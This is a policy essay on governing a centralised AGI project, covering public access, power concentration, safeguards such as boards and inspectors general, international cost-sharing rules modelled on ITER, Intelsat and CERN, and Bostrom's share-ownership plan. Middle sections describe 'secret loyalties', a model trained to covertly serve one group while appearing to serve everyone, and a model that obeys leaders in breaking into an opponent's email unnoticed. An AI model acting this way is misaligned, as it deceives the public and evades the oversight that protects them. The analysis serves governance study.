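| The public | None | Protection and older models | Civilian products |

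Security agencies already tend to get access first. Ordinary customers could not use Anthropic's Mythos model, but in early June 2026 reports suggested that the National Security Agency was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review.

Contractors would give up some control and gain a head start. Boeing built long-range bombers for the US military and then used the technology in the 707, an early jet airliner. Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to do the same, with the government reserving military uses for itself and civilian products following "once the initial peril has passed". He doesn't say who would decide that it had passed, or by when. After the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it took nine years before companies could apply to see restricted data for civilian business.

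Until then, the public might have only old models. Aschenbrenner thinks developers would keep publishing open models that are a couple of years behind. In December 2026 that would mean a model from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that o1 scored 2 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that its successor scored 25 per cent months later.

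Aschenbrenner suggests a pact with allies, similar to the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would contribute companies, chips and factories. The United States shut Britain out of its nuclear research in 1946, which shows why allies would want terms that outlast the emergency. Under his plan, other countries, including some that are not democracies, would get peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

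Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a public, civilian programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief AI officer. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, but Apollo was open enough to inspire schoolchildren and train engineers. Chessen and Martell want the AI programme to include AI education and local offices that help small businesses adopt the technology, like the offices that advise American farmers.

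They also warn that a secret, military project would make the public distrust AI, as the association with weapons did with nuclear power. The Apollo comparison is less helpful on access, because Apollo's scholarships and inventions reached many people but only astronauts flew in the spacecraft. Similarly, an open AI project could still reserve its best model for its own use.

### Does one project concentrate power more than several?

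A single project would probably concentrate power more than several would, though it's hard to say by how much. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives three reasons.

A single project would hold more chips and talent than any one of several competing projects would, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its mistakes or abuses. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best model. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can't supervise each of five companies as closely as a single project.

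Forethought's main argument on the other side is that power might concentrate even without a single project. Rising training costs could leave only a few developers, and the leader could pull far ahead once AI does most AI research. A single project would also end the race between Western companies, which tempts them to neglect safety. It could probably afford better security, though it would be a more attractive target. China might respond by centralising its own efforts.

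Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but Forethought is very uncertain about this. It thinks how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

Aschenbrenner sees private companies as the greater danger. He argues that democracies control nuclear weapons through laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by letting many companies own them, and that these safeguards have lasted far longer than any AI company's governance. War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies, whose decisions about releasing models could harm millions of people, to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch.

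The argument about generals is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a government needs many people to carry out an order with ordinary weapons. Aschenbrenner himself says that a chief executive with superintelligence could seize power without help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of an official. If a president's aide wanted to break into an opponent's email, human hackers might refuse or call a journalist, but a model that obeyed the project's leaders would do it. If no one else had a model of similar ability, the break-in might go unnoticed.

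Forethought also worries about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everybody. Independent experts with comparable systems would be most likely to find one, and there would be fewer such experts outside a single project.

The events of June 2026 support Forethought's argument on access. When the US government shut down Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model. Under a single Western project, they would have had to rely on older or foreign models.

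### Could anyone enforce the safeguards?

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests safeguards for a project that the US government controls directly. Most have precedents, but few of those precedents gave outsiders the power to overrule the people in charge.

Congress would have to know about the project to pass the laws behind any strong safeguard. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Even Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. Congress could also refuse to fund the project, which would be hard to hide if it needed hundreds of billions of dollars. But a briefing can't show whether a model has a secret loyalty, so Congress would need its own technical staff with the right to test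 the model.

A board could have more day-to-day influence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian one with technical expertise and the legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. It could draw on two existing American bodies:

- The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. Its members need proven expertise in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party. The Department of Energy must answer its recommendations but can reject them.
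- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for nuclear power stations and has the final say over their licences.

The AI board would need the second kind of power, but Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic decisions to others. Such a board could find a model safe and have no say when officials used the model against their opponents or refused it to hospitals. The board or another body would need a separate duty to protect access.

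Inspectors general could examine the project's records. Each large federal agency has one, who can demand documents and hear complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets an unclassified version within 60 days. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that these offices know enough about AI and suggests a special inspector general, like the one who tracked American spending in Afghanistan. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

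Courts would probably be the weakest check, because people can't sue over a wrong they don't know about. A company could challenge the June 2026 order against Fable 5 only because Anthropic had announced it. In a secret project, the government could also ask judges to exclude evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Judges with security clearances could hear cases in private, but someone would still have to bring them.

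The project's own staff would be the first to know about a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any of them halt a training run briefly, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She would also let staff challenge decisions anonymously through a representative. Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but that is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. These safeguards would weaken as AI replaced the staff.

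Giving outsiders access could itself be a safeguard. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to basic training and safety testing, and making it share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Outsiders would notice immediately if the supply stopped, whereas a breach of an internal rule might stay hidden for years. But they couldn't easily tell whether the project was holding back a much better model. Forethought also points out that sharing would only be a policy, and a monopoly could abandon it more easily than a company that needs customers to survive could stop selling.

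### Three ways to share what several countries paid for

Countries that help fund a joint project can bargain for access before they pay. Three international projects show what they might ask for.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The European Union pays about 45 per cent of the cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay about 9 per cent each. Every member has the right to use all the intellectual property the project produces, regardless of how much it contributes.

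Intelsat was a consortium that countries created in 1964 to build a satellite communications network. Each member owned a share that changed with its use of the network. The United States started with about 61 per cent, and its share fell as others joined and used more. Votes on one governing body were largely proportional to shares, while another body gave each country one vote, as Bostrom describes. Non-member countries could still buy the service. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

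CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, charges its member states roughly according to national income. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results, so a physicist in a country that has paid nothing can read them. But scientists who want to use its accelerators have to propose or join an experiment.

Suppose five countries spend $20 billion on a shared AI model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a leading computing cluster will cost close to that much in 2028. Country A pays $8 billion, B $5 billion, C $4 billion, D $2 billion and E $1 billion.

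| Rule | Weights | Hosted use | Outputs | What E gets for $1 billion | A country that paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | All five countries | Each country runs its own copy | Each country keeps its own | A full copy of the model | Nothing, unless a member shares |
| Intelsat | The consortium only | Members and paying customers | Each user keeps its own | As much use as it pays for, and a 5 per cent share at first | Can buy the service |
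| CERN, if the model counts as a result | Everyone | Anyone who runs a copy | Each user keeps its own | The same as everyone else | The same as E |
| CERN, if the model counts as a machine | The laboratory only | Researchers with approved projects | Everyone | A chance to use the model, and all published results | All published results, and perhaps some use |

The ITER rule is the most generous to small funders. Country E gets a model that cost $20 billion, and no other country can switch off its copy. E would still need its own computers to run the model, and A might object to paying eight times as much for the same thing. The rule also creates five places from which someone could steal the weights. Stolen fusion plans are less of a problem, because the thief would still have to build a reactor.

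Under the Intelsat rule, countries would pay for what they used. Suppose that in the second year A accounts for 30 per cent of the use, B for 25, C for 15, D for 10 and E for 20. If the project is still worth $20 billion, E has to buy another 15 per cent of it for $3 billion, paying $2 billion to A and $1 billion to C. E also gets more votes on the main board. But if all the data centres were in A, its government could cut off the others, as the US government did to Fable 5's foreign users.

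How the CERN rule would apply depends on whether the model is more like a scientific result or an accelerator. Publishing the weights would suit a model like Switzerland's Apertus, but it would be reckless for one as good at hacking as Mythos. Treating a dangerous model like an accelerator would let scientists use it under supervision and publish what they found, but this would do little for a small business or someone who wanted help with a tax form.

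For a dangerous model, the five countries could combine the first two rules. The consortium would host the model in several countries, charge for use and keep an encrypted copy of the weights for each member. If the service cut off E without an agreed reason, the other members could release the key to E's copy. This would normally keep the weights in fewer hands than the ITER rule, but E would still depend on the others to honour the agreement.

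### The Oxford blueprint

The *Blueprint* is the fullest plan for such a partnership. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published it in November 2025, and its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is written for "bridge powers", countries that have strong AI researchers and computers but can't match the United States or China alone. The *Blueprint* argues that countries that buy American or Chinese models risk having them withdrawn, while those that avoid the best models risk falling behind. Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to some American models in September 2026, which is a good example of the first risk.

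The economic case, as for an "Airbus for AI", is that members share the cost of training and each pays for its own citizens' use. The partnership would pool computers, researchers and specialised data. Companies in member countries would get "guaranteed, cheap access" to the models and build their own products on them.

Abecassis and colleagues leave the main decision about access to the founding members, who could license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these approaches. They suggest that members might receive access in proportion to what they contribute. This works for hosted models, because a member could receive 5 per cent of the computing time, but 5 per cent of a model's weights would be useless. Proportional access would also give a poor country with a large population far less per person than a small rich one.

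The partnership would start far behind the United States. According to the *Blueprint*, the other G7 countries had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. Planned European gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips, but under the EU's 2026 rules the public might control only about a third of their computing time. The partnership would also need American chips at first, so it would still depend on the United States.

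The estimate of available talent is optimistic too. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China. The count includes anyone who comes from another country, even if they have worked in California for 20 years and might not move home in response to a patriotic appeal.

Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that a project modelled on CERN would need huge government funding and might move too slowly to compete. He also thinks it would struggle to stop staff from many countries leaking its secrets. Abecassis and colleagues recognise the danger of slow decisions, so they want appointed managers to run the project without waiting for consensus. They also argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single government to decide to withhold a model from outsiders. The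 same disagreements could delay a release that most members wanted.

### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom would rather leave AI development to private companies and encourage people everywhere to buy shares in them. Governments could invest too, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign investors to sell. Charities and pension funds could hold shares for people too poor to buy their own.

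He argues that share ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would leave 95.8 per cent of the world's people with no stake. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. A national project in which every American had an equal stake would have a worldwide coefficient of about 0.96, and he estimates that the coefficient for share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. The gap is small, and both figures are close to the maximum.

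Control could be much more concentrated than profit. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. If 90 per cent of the shares had one vote each, 9 per cent had ten and 1 per cent had 1,000, that 1 per cent would carry about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely.

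The plan would also give people money and votes without guaranteeing that they could use the models. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales of the best models to foreigners, and even to its own citizens. A shareholder in Lagos could then own part of a company whose products she couldn't use, as Singaporeans did in June 2026. He suggests that companies might offer free tools to avoid public resentment, but they could choose not to.

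One of his methods for protecting investors could also protect users. Data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending them a coded signal, so a large group could shut them down if the host broke its promises. If a shutdown required two-thirds of 15 countries, for example, ten could stop the service until the host restored access for the rest. But a shutdown would cut off everyone, including the users it was meant to help, and the host would have to accept the arrangement before the machines became too valuable to put at risk.
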